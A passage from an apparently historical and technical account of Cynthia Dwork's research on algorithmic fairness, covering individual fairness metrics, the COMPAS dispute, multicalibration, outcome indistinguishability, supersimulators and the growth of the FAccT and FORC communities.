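Differential privacy is a special case of the fairness condition in which x and y are databases instead of people and M is the procedure that publishes a statistic. The distance d(x, y) is ε times the number of records by which the databases differ, and D is the logarithm of the largest ratio between an outcome's probabilities under the two databases. When the databases differ by one person's record, the condition limits every such ratio to e^ε, as the 2006 definition requires.

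This second measure is stricter for the two loan applicants. Their chances of refusal are 0.30 and 0.45, a ratio of 1.5, and the logarithm of that ratio is about 0.41. Dwork and her co-authors also used the exponential mechanism, an algorithm from privacy research, as a faster alternative to the linear program, and proved that its loss is small for some kinds of metric.

The analogy does not extend to how distance is measured. Anyone can count the records by which two databases differ, but deciding how far apart two loan applicants are requires a judgment about what ought to matter.

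### Who supplies the metric?

Dwork and her co-authors knew that the metric was the weak point, and called justifying it "one of the most challenging aspects of our framework". They expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organization to propose it, and wanted it to be public and open to revision. They argued that lenders and colleges already use metrics, such as credit scores or combinations of grades and test scores, and often keep them hidden. They thought machine learning could help measure distances within a group, but that comparing people from different groups might need human insight.

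Five years later Dwork sounded less hopeful. She told Quanta that the problem was much harder than privacy, that she doubted people could agree on who is similar to whom, and that she had no idea how to learn a good answer from data. The right distance between two people may also depend on the task, since an advertiser may reasonably treat them differently when selling hair products but not when selling loans. She proposed "sunshine", by which she meant publishing the metric, expecting it to be wrong at first, and letting people argue about it.

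The philosopher Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, accepts treating similar people similarly as one useful test of fairness but denies that it defines fairness. A college that rejects every applicant meets this condition, yet qualified applicants could rightly complain. The 2011 paper had already noted that treating everyone identically always satisfies the condition. A college's own interests would normally stop it from rejecting everyone, but those interests have nothing to do with fairness.

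Fleisher also describes two universities whose software takes race into account. One program has learned from past decisions to prefer white applicants, and this preference predicts success accurately because Black students face racism on campus and at work. The other adds points to Black applicants' test scores to make up for unequal access to test preparation. Each university can write a metric under which its software meets the condition. The condition does not specify which metric is fair, so people must make that moral judgment first. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2023) makes the related criticism that the condition is very weak under some metrics.

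One reply, which Fleisher calls promising, is that a metric gathers society's moral judgments in one place, and the condition can then be used to find decisions that conflict with them. The 2011 paper proposed something close to this when it left the metric to outsiders. The circularity therefore rules out individual fairness as a definition of fairness, but it is a much smaller problem when the condition is used to audit a lender.

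Getting those judgments from people is risky. Several researchers have tried to learn a metric by asking a panel to judge which people are similar. Averaging many answers removes random errors, but Fleisher points out that it does not remove a bias the whole panel shares. He recommends also checking group statistics, which might expose such a bias.

His last objection is that some values can't be measured on one scale. An admissions committee can't choose between Bridget, who volunteers for charity, and Claire, who wins science competitions. Claire then raises her SAT score from 1300 to 1320, and the committee still can't choose. If being unable to choose means that two candidates are equally far from an ideal student, Claire must be as far away as Bridget both before and after the new score. But the new score brings her closer to the ideal, so no set of distances can match the committee's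 judgments.

This argument seems weaker than the others. Indecision doesn't have to mean that the distances are exactly equal, and the condition uses distances only as upper limits. If the committee misjudges a distance by 0.01, the permitted gap in admission chances changes by one percentage point, so a rough metric could still catch large injustices.

Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, would give up the metric. He notes that several equally accurate models can imply very different similarities between people, with no principled way to choose among them. He would compare groups instead, so that if 30 percent of one group and 20 percent of another default on loans, the groups' average risk scores should differ by 10 percentage points. This test is easier to apply, but it doesn't detect a lender swapping the scores of a strong and a weak applicant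 from the same group, because the group's average stays the same. Eva replies that other group tests, such as comparing error rates, would detect many such swaps. However, a single swap would barely change their results, and the strong applicant would still have good reason to complain.

In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2019) argues that it is a mistake to set the two approaches against each other, because both express the same moral concerns. Fleisher likewise wants researchers to use them together.

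### From one paper to a conference

Zemel, Pitassi and Dwork had already tried to combine the two in *Learning Fair Representations* (2013), written with Yu Wu and Kevin Swersky. Their program replaces each person's record with the probabilities that the person belongs to each of a few typical profiles. It chooses the profiles so that both groups are spread across them in the same way, while the probabilities still preserve most of the record and predict the outcome. People with similar records get similar probabilities. The program also learns how much weight to give each attribute when it measures similarity. These weights stand in for the missing metric, though they come from patterns in data instead of moral judgments. According to Dwork's CV, the paper won the test-of-time award in 2023 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

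Hardt did more than any of his co-authors to build a research community around the subject. He wrote his doctoral thesis, *A Study of Privacy and Fairness in Sensitive Data Analysis* (Hardt, 2011), at Princeton under Boaz Barak. In it, he recalls that Kunal Talwar introduced him to differential privacy during an internship at Microsoft Research, where Dwork worked. He names Dwork as one of three mentors and thanks her for the chance to help develop "a new notion". The fairness paper is the thesis's last chapter.

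On December 12, 2014, Hardt and Solon Barocas, who studied the ethics and law of data mining, held a one-day workshop in Montreal at NIPS, another leading machine learning conference. The workshop became known as FAT/ML. In *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (2014), they cited a White House review that warned of harms from big data beyond the loss of privacy. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil attended, and in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a post on her blog mathbabe, she credited the organizers with bringing together people from law, computer science and policy. Dwork was not an organizer, but in an interview reposted by The Living Library she pointed to the workshop's resources as grounds for optimism.

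Algorithmic fairness became much better known in May 2016, when the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to commit another crime. Among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45 percent of Black people as higher risk, compared with 23 percent of white people. Defenders of the program replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both races. Carey and Wu (2022) explain in *The Fairness Field Guide* that both sides were right, and that researchers later proved the two kinds of equality generally can't both hold.

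For example, suppose that in each of two groups of 100 people, a test flags 80 percent of those who will reoffend and 20 percent of those who will not.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 16 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 80% | 50% |

The error rates are equal, but a flagged person in the second group is much less likely to reoffend than one in the first. Error rates and the reliability of a flag can both be equal across groups only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

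Later in 2016 Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro published *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, in which they favored equal error rates. Their main criterion, equalized odds, requires a classifier to accept qualified people at the same rate in every group, and unqualified people at the same rate in every group. A looser version applies only to qualified people. If a lender approves 80 percent of the reliable borrowers in one group and 60 percent in another, it can lower the second group's cutoff until the rates match, without retraining its model. In *Differentially Private Fair Learning*, Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues call the method "appealingly simple" but note that it must use each person's group when making a decision, which can look like discrimination.

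Hardt had thus moved from individual to group fairness. Equalized odds needs no similarity metric, only a record of who turned out to be qualified, though that record can also be biased. Engineers understandably preferred it, since companies usually have data on past outcomes but almost never have an agreed measure of how similar their customers are.

The workshops grew into the first FAT* conference, held at New York University on February 23 and 24, 2018. The asterisk is a wildcard, because the conference covered more than machine learning. FAT* Conference (2018) listed FAT/ML first among the workshops it built on, which included others on recommender systems and on ethics in language processing. The conference later joined the ACM, the main professional society in computing, and took its present name, FAccT.

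Hardt also wrote a textbook with Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, *Fairness and Machine Learning*. It sorts most group fairness criteria into three families, which require equal acceptance rates, equal error rates or predictions that mean the same for every group. Hardt worked at Google from 2015 to 2017 and then taught at Berkeley. He is now a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany. His personal page also lists him as co-founder of a venture called grubel since 2026.

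### How much of the field began with Dwork

The formal study of fairness in classification began before the 2011 paper. Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini published *Discrimination-Aware Data Mining* in 2008, and Faruk Kamiran and Toon Calders were training classifiers to avoid discrimination by 2009. The 2011 paper cites none of this work. Researchers in educational testing had debated mathematical definitions of a fair test as early as the 1960s. Hardt therefore claimed too much when he wrote in his thesis that the fairness chapter would "initiate the formal study" of the subject. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center also goes too far in its profile *Cynthia Dwork*, which credits her with initiating it.

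The paper introduced the condition on pairs of people, proved results about when it produces equal acceptance rates, and linked it to differential privacy. Other theorists took up these contributions, and Fleisher cites eight later works that adopt or adapt the definition. He also describes group fairness as the dominant approach in the field, and the COMPAS dispute was probably more important to that approach than anything Dwork wrote.

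Legal scholars started elsewhere. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Barocas and Andrew Selbst showed how data mining could disadvantage minorities in ways that would be hard to challenge under American employment law. Course reading lists also suggest several origins, though they are weak evidence. Narayanan's *Annotated reading list for COS 597E* (2017) shows that he began his Princeton course with a blog post by Hardt. A course reader from Data, Responsibly lists a 1996 article on bias in computer systems and ProPublica's investigation for the first week. Dwork's paper founded the theory of individual fairness, and her clearest link to the wider community is through Hardt.

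Some members of that community came to distrust formal definitions altogether. At the 2019 FAT* conference, Selbst, danah boyd, Sorelle Friedler, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Janet Vertesi argued that computer scientists study a classifier's inputs and outputs and leave out the people and institutions around it. A risk score may satisfy the formal definitions and still do harm, depending on how judges use it. Keyes, Hutson and Durbin made a similar point through satire in *A Mulching Proposal* (2019). They describe an algorithm that selects old people to be turned into food, then improve its fairness, accountability and transparency without asking whether it should exist.

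Individual fairness is also open to this criticism. The 2011 paper described its approach as "local" and noted that many fair decisions need not produce a just society. Still, Dwork did not treat fairness as a purely technical question. In November 2016 she helped run "Defining Fairness", a workshop at Harvard for computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers, and from 2017 to 2021 she advised AI Now, an institute that studies the social effects of AI. Her definition also cannot be applied until somebody has decided which differences between people should count, so at least part of the argument about social context has to happen first.

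## Students and collaborators extend the fairness theory, 2018 to 2026

The 2011 definition of individual fairness needed a similarity metric that nobody had, and it covered only a single decision made in isolation. From 2018, Dwork worked on both problems with young researchers at Harvard and with colleagues at Stanford and the Weizmann Institute in Israel.

Pranay Tankala describes himself on his website as Dwork's PhD student. He was an intern at Apple in 2025 and still listed Harvard as his affiliation in April 2026. Christina Ilvento was probably also Dwork's doctoral student. She worked on fairness at Harvard from 2018 to 2020 and wrote three papers on it with Dwork. Ilvento's publication list ends in 2024 with a paper on measuring online advertising with differential privacy.

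Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum are colleagues of Dwork's who earned their doctorates under other advisers. Reingold finished his at Weizmann in 1998 under Moni Naor, a cryptographer and frequent co-author of Dwork's, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project. He is now a professor at Stanford. Rothblum's adviser at MIT was Shafi Goldwasser, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science. He later spent three years at Microsoft Research in Silicon Valley, where Dwork and Reingold also worked, and joined Weizmann in 2016. An undated page for an Apple workshop lists him as an Apple researcher.

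Michael Kim and Gal Yona came to the subject through these two. Kim earned his doctorate at Stanford in 2020 and later joined the faculty at Cornell. Yona studied under Rothblum at Weizmann and interned with Dwork at Microsoft in 2019. She now works at Google Research in Tel Aviv on making language models more factual.

### Fair decisions that combine unfairly

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, showed that individual fairness can fail badly when two different tasks compete for the same person. Differential privacy, by contrast, composes well because the epsilons of separate computations add up.

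Their main example is a web page with room for one advertisement. Suppose Nina and Paul are equally suited to a job, so the recruiter bids for each of them with probability 0.8. A seller of household goods bids for Nina, a new mother, with probability 0.75 and for Paul with probability 0.25. This is fair by the seller's own metric if they are at least 0.5 apart as shoppers. The seller pays more and wins whenever both bid, so the chances of seeing the job advertisement are

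Nina: (1 − 0.75) × 0.8 = 0.20

Paul: (1 − 0.25) × 0.8 = 0.60

Each advertiser has behaved fairly, yet Paul is three times as likely to hear about the job. Dwork and Ilvento proved that changing the rule for picking the winner can't solve this problem in general, because for any two tasks with nontrivial metrics and any such rule, some pair of individually fair classifiers gives an unfair result. They cite a field study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker in which an advertisement meant to be gender-neutral reached men and women unequally because of high demand for some groups' attention.

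Their remedy is for the website to pick one of the tasks at random and then run only that advertiser's classifier. If each task is equally likely to be picked, Nina and Paul each see the job advertisement with probability 0.4. However, the remedy leaves the slot empty more often. In this example it is empty 35 percent of the time, up from an average of 10 percent.

Checking group statistics may not reveal the problem. If the recruiter notices that too few women see its advertisement, it can bid more for women in general. It will then reach more women without children, but the seller will still outbid it for mothers. The totals for men and women now match, even though mothers still don't see the advertisement. The recruiter may not even be allowed to record who is a parent.

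Repeated decisions on the same task can also widen a gap. Suppose two students are 0.1 apart, and every college admits one with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.1. If both apply to five colleges, their chances of getting into at least one are 67 percent and 41 percent. The gap grows from 10 points to 26, although it would eventually shrink if they applied to many more colleges.

Requiring fairness in every task can also harm users. *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* (2020) cites a proof that no advertising system can guarantee both this kind of fairness and good overall welfare, and examples where requiring it leaves every user worse off. The paper proposes letting each user choose a few categories of advertisement and guaranteeing fairness within each category.

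Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, studied decisions made in stages, such as hiring a team and later promoting its best member. A company could put each minority candidate it hires on a team with a stronger majority candidate, either out of malice or to provide a mentor. The minority candidates will then rarely win promotion, but an auditor who checks each stage separately will miss the problem because the hiring and the comparison within each team can both be fair on their own.

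The company could avoid this by designing both stages together, but then it could never change its pay rules. Dwork and her co-authors instead ask it to state in advance which kinds of pay and promotion rules it might use. It must then hire so that similar candidates have similar chances of joining each kind of team, with teams grouped by how those rules would treat them. Any pay or promotion rule of the stated kinds will then be fair.

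### Getting by without a full metric

Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, proposed building the missing metric from the answers of a fair-minded person, whom she calls an arbiter. People find it hard to say that two applicants are 0.37 apart but much easier to say which of two applicants is more like a third, so her method relies mostly on comparisons of the second kind.

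The method works because individual fairness only sets an upper limit on how differently two people may be treated. If the estimated distances are too small, the classifier treats people more alike than it has to, which is still fair. Suppose the arbiter compares everyone with a reference applicant, Rosa, and places Lena at 0.3 from her and Max at 0.5. Lena and Max must then be at least 0.2 apart, so 0.2 is a safe estimate.

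For 1,000 applicants, the arbiter needs roughly 10,000 easy comparisons to rank everyone by distance from Rosa. She then gives actual distances, which are harder to judge, for the people at the two ends of the ranking. If those distances differ too much, the ranking is split into smaller sections and she does the same for each, until the two ends of every section are nearly the same distance from Rosa. The number of these harder questions grows very slowly with the number of applicants.

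Using one reference person can underestimate how different two people are. If Lena and Max are both 0.3 from Rosa, the estimated distance between them is 0, though they could be as much as 0.6 apart. Ilvento therefore uses several reference people and takes the largest estimate. A more serious weakness is that the method depends on the arbiter being consistent and free of explicit bias. Ilvento allows for some imprecision in the arbiter's answers, but the method would reproduce any prejudice the arbiter didn't know she had.

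Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, gave up on protecting every pair of people. They require fairness on average within each of many sets of pairs. For every set S in a chosen collection, a predictor f must satisfy

average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over S ≤ average of d(x, x′) over S + τ

where d is the metric and τ is a small allowance. A panel of experts then only has to judge a random sample of pairs. The number it must judge grows with the logarithm of the number of sets, so going from a thousand sets to a million only about doubles it.

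The protection depends on which sets are in the collection. If the sets only compare whole racial groups, a lender could still favor unqualified members of one group over qualified members of another. With finer sets, the guarantee comes close to the original one. For example, if predictions are on a scale from −1 to 1, the average distance in a set is 0.01 and τ is 0.01, the predictions for at least 90 percent of the set's pairs differ by no more than the pair's distance plus 0.2.

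### Multicalibration

Meanwhile, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum had found a requirement that needs no metric, and they published it in 2018 with Úrsula Hébert-Johnson. Dwork was not an author. Michael Kearns, Aaron Roth and colleagues developed a related idea at about the same time.

If a predictor is calibrated, about 30 percent of the people with a score of 0.3 turn out to have the outcome. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) explains that such a predictor may still score one group too low and offset the error by scoring others too high. Suppose 1,000 people have a score of 0.3 and 300 of them have the outcome, but 100 of those 300 belong to a subgroup of 200. The score is right overall, but the true rate is 50 percent in the subgroup and 25 percent among everyone else.

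Multicalibration requires the scores to be right within every group in a large, specified collection, and the groups may overlap. For a group G and a score v, the error is

(share of all people who are in G and have score v) × |average outcome among them − v|

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) sums a measure of this kind over all scores. If the 1,000 people are the whole population, the subgroup's error is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. A group of 10 people who all have the outcome would add only 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007, so even this severe mistake would go uncorrected with a tolerance of 0.01.

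The repair algorithm starts from any predictor and searches for a group in which people with the same score have too large an average error. When it finds one, it changes those people's scores to the rate observed among them. Here it would raise the subgroup's scores from 0.3 to 0.5. The other 800 people's scores would then be too high on average, so it would lower them to 0.25. It repeats this until no group's error exceeds the tolerance.

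Fixing the predictions for one group can create errors for another that overlaps with it, but the process eventually stops because every repair reduces the overall mean squared error. Raising the subgroup's scores reduces it by 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.008. The error is at most 1 at the start and can't fall below 0, so there can be at most 125 repairs of this size. Hardt and Rothblum's private query method has a similar limit on its corrections.

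The algorithm checks the same data repeatedly, so it can overfit, as an analyst can when reusing an ordinary holdout set. Hébert-Johnson and her co-authors used differential privacy to control the overfitting, drawing on the research behind the reusable holdout.

### Outcomes that no test can tell apart

Dwork, Kim, Reingold, Rothblum and Yona published the next step, outcome indistinguishability, in 2021. They asked what it means to say that one patient has a 70 percent chance of surviving for five years, when she will either survive or not and nobody can repeat those five years to check the number.

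They borrowed their answer from cryptography. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string into a long one. Its output is not truly random, but cryptographers accept it if no efficient test can tell the difference. Dwork and her co-authors likewise ask whether a test can tell real outcomes from outcomes simulated with the predictor's probabilities. As *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) sets out the basic version, every test A in a chosen class must satisfy

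|Pr[A(x, y) = 1] − Pr[A(x, ỹ) = 1]| ≤ ε

Here x is a random person, y is the real outcome, ỹ is a simulated one, and ε is the tolerated difference, which is unrelated to privacy. One possible test outputs 1 if a person is in the subgroup, has a score of 0.3 and has the outcome. Among the 1,000 people above, it outputs 1 for 100 people in the real data and for about 60 in the simulated data, which is 30 percent of 200. The difference is 4 percentage points, the same 0.04 as before.

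Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Supersimulators*, describe four levels of this requirement, which differ in what the test may see:

| The test sees | Also known as |
|---|---|
| The person and the outcome | Multiaccuracy |
| The person's score as well | Multicalibration |
| Scores for other people it asks about | Oracle access |
| The predictor's code | Code access |

A predictor can pass the tests even if its scores don't match people's true risks. Two predictors can give the same patient very different scores and both pass, if telling the predictors apart takes more computation or information than the tests can use.

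### Supersimulators and the work of 2026

*Supersimulators* brought the idea back to complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. In 2009 Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan proved that any yes-or-no function, however complicated, has a fairly simple stand-in that fools every test up to a given size, measured in logic gates. Their stand-in is larger than the tests it fools, and two arguments in their paper and one in a later paper suggested that this was unavoidable.

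The earlier arguments fix a size first and then choose a function that is hard for that size. Dwork and Tankala instead fix the function first and show that there is always some size s at which a stand-in no larger than s fools tests as large as s¹⁰⁰, with a tolerance of 0.1. They call such a stand-in a supersimulator.

One way to see why is to build a stand-in that fools small tests, then look for a much larger test that distinguishes it from the real function. If such a test exists, the next step is to build a bigger stand-in that fools tests of that size too, and search again. Each round brings the stand-in closer to the real function by at least a minimum amount, so after a limited number of rounds no such test remains. The result is useful for proving other theorems, but nobody could run it in practice, because for inputs of n bits the proof allows s to be as large as n raised to the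 power 10³⁰⁰. Dwork and Tankala note that the 2021 paper already contained the result implicitly, in its construction for tests that can read the predictor's code, but nobody had explored what it meant for complexity theory.

Dwork and Tankala incorporated this paper into their next one, *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2026). In it, they ask which properties of an unknown function a small program can check from a few random examples. They show that these are essentially the properties that depend only on the function's averages over a few easily recognized parts of its domain. An example is whether the function equals 1 for most inputs that begin with 0.

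The paper also connects this work to privacy through a differentially private algorithm for summarizing a large network, such as a network of friendships. The summary divides the members into blocks and reports how densely each pair of blocks is connected. The algorithm samples some members, looks only at the links among them and uses the exponential mechanism to pick a well-fitting summary at random. The privacy guarantee covers a person together with all their links. The sample size doesn't depend on the size of the network, though the constants in results of this kind can be extremely large.

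Others have extended outcome indistinguishability to new kinds of prediction. *Defensive Generation* (2026) gives an efficient method for models that learn as data arrive and generate outcomes with many parts instead of a single yes or no.

### What multicalibration costs and whether it helps

Multicalibration can need far more data than ordinary calibration, most clearly when predictions arrive one at a time. With the best known methods, the total error over T predictions grows in proportion to T^(2/3), and *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) shows that no method can do substantially better in general. Ignoring constants, the average error is 0.01 after a million predictions and 0.001 after a billion.

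The other drawback is that searching a rich collection of groups for one with wrong scores can be as computationally hard as a difficult machine learning problem, so in practice developers must use groups that a program can search quickly. They also need data that show who belongs to each group. In the job example, mothers would get no protection if the recruiter couldn't record parenthood.

A multicalibrated predictor can still reproduce unfairness in the outcomes recorded in its data. If the police arrest people from one neighborhood more often for the same conduct, a multicalibrated predictor of arrests will correctly predict more arrests there.

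The evidence on practical benefits is mixed. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) lists good results on face images, income data and national health surveys. In a paper whose abstract appears on his Stanford University page, Omer Reingold and his co-authors used multicalibration to apply data from one population to others with a different makeup. Statisticians usually reweight the data separately for each new population. A single multicalibrated predictor did about as well, and researchers did not have to know the new population in advance.

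These results come largely from people who developed the method. A broader comparison by Dutch Hansen, Siddartha Devic and colleagues in 2024, covering tables, images and text, was less favorable. Models that were already well calibrated overall tended to be fairly accurate within groups too, so the extra step added little. It did help poorly calibrated models and some large image and language models. A 2024 proof cited by Dwork and Tankala gives a theoretical reason to expect little benefit from the extra step. It shows that training a neural network to minimize squared error makes it multicalibrated automatically, except at a limited number of network sizes. Multicalibration therefore seems most useful for checking a model, and for repairing one that is poorly calibrated or will be used on a new population.

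Checking whether a model is multicalibrated requires reliable records of outcomes, which many organizations lack. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) gives methods for measuring and correcting calibration errors when the recorded outcomes are incomplete or indirect.

### A conference, a collaboration and summer schools

Dwork and Reingold founded the Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing (FORC), which first met in June 2020. In her CV, Dwork describes it as a yearly conference for "mathematically strong research in computation and society writ large".

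It covers privacy as well as fairness, and authors can also present work they have published elsewhere, as Dwork's group did with outcome indistinguishability in 2021.

FAccT, the conference that grew out of Hardt and Barocas's workshops, brings computer scientists together with lawyers, social scientists and critics of formal definitions. A study of how judges use risk scores would suit it. FORC is a much narrower community, better suited to work such as a proof about how much data multicalibration needs. Some researchers attend both, and Dwork had a paper at the first FAT* conference in 2018. Ilvento wrote or co-wrote three of the papers at FORC's first meeting, and Dwork, Reingold and Rothblum won its best paper award in 2023.

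Reingold also directs the Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness, which the private Simons Foundation funds. Dwork's CV lists 13 members, including Rothblum, Roth, Pitassi, Blum and Ligett, as well as Naor, who supervised Reingold, and Goldwasser, who supervised Rothblum. The collaboration's grant and an agreement with the Census Bureau helped pay for the work on supersimulators.

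To train newcomers, Dwork helped organize summer programs on fairness at the Simons Institute in Berkeley in 2018 and 2019, and she and Rothblum taught a graduate summer school at UCLA in 2022. She paired some of these programs with workshops for people outside mathematics. In 2019 she worked with the legal scholar Patricia Williams on a workshop about racial bias in data, and in 2022 the sociologist Ruha Benjamin joined them for one about sex and gender. According to her Harvard profile, Dwork also founded the Hire Aspirations Institute.
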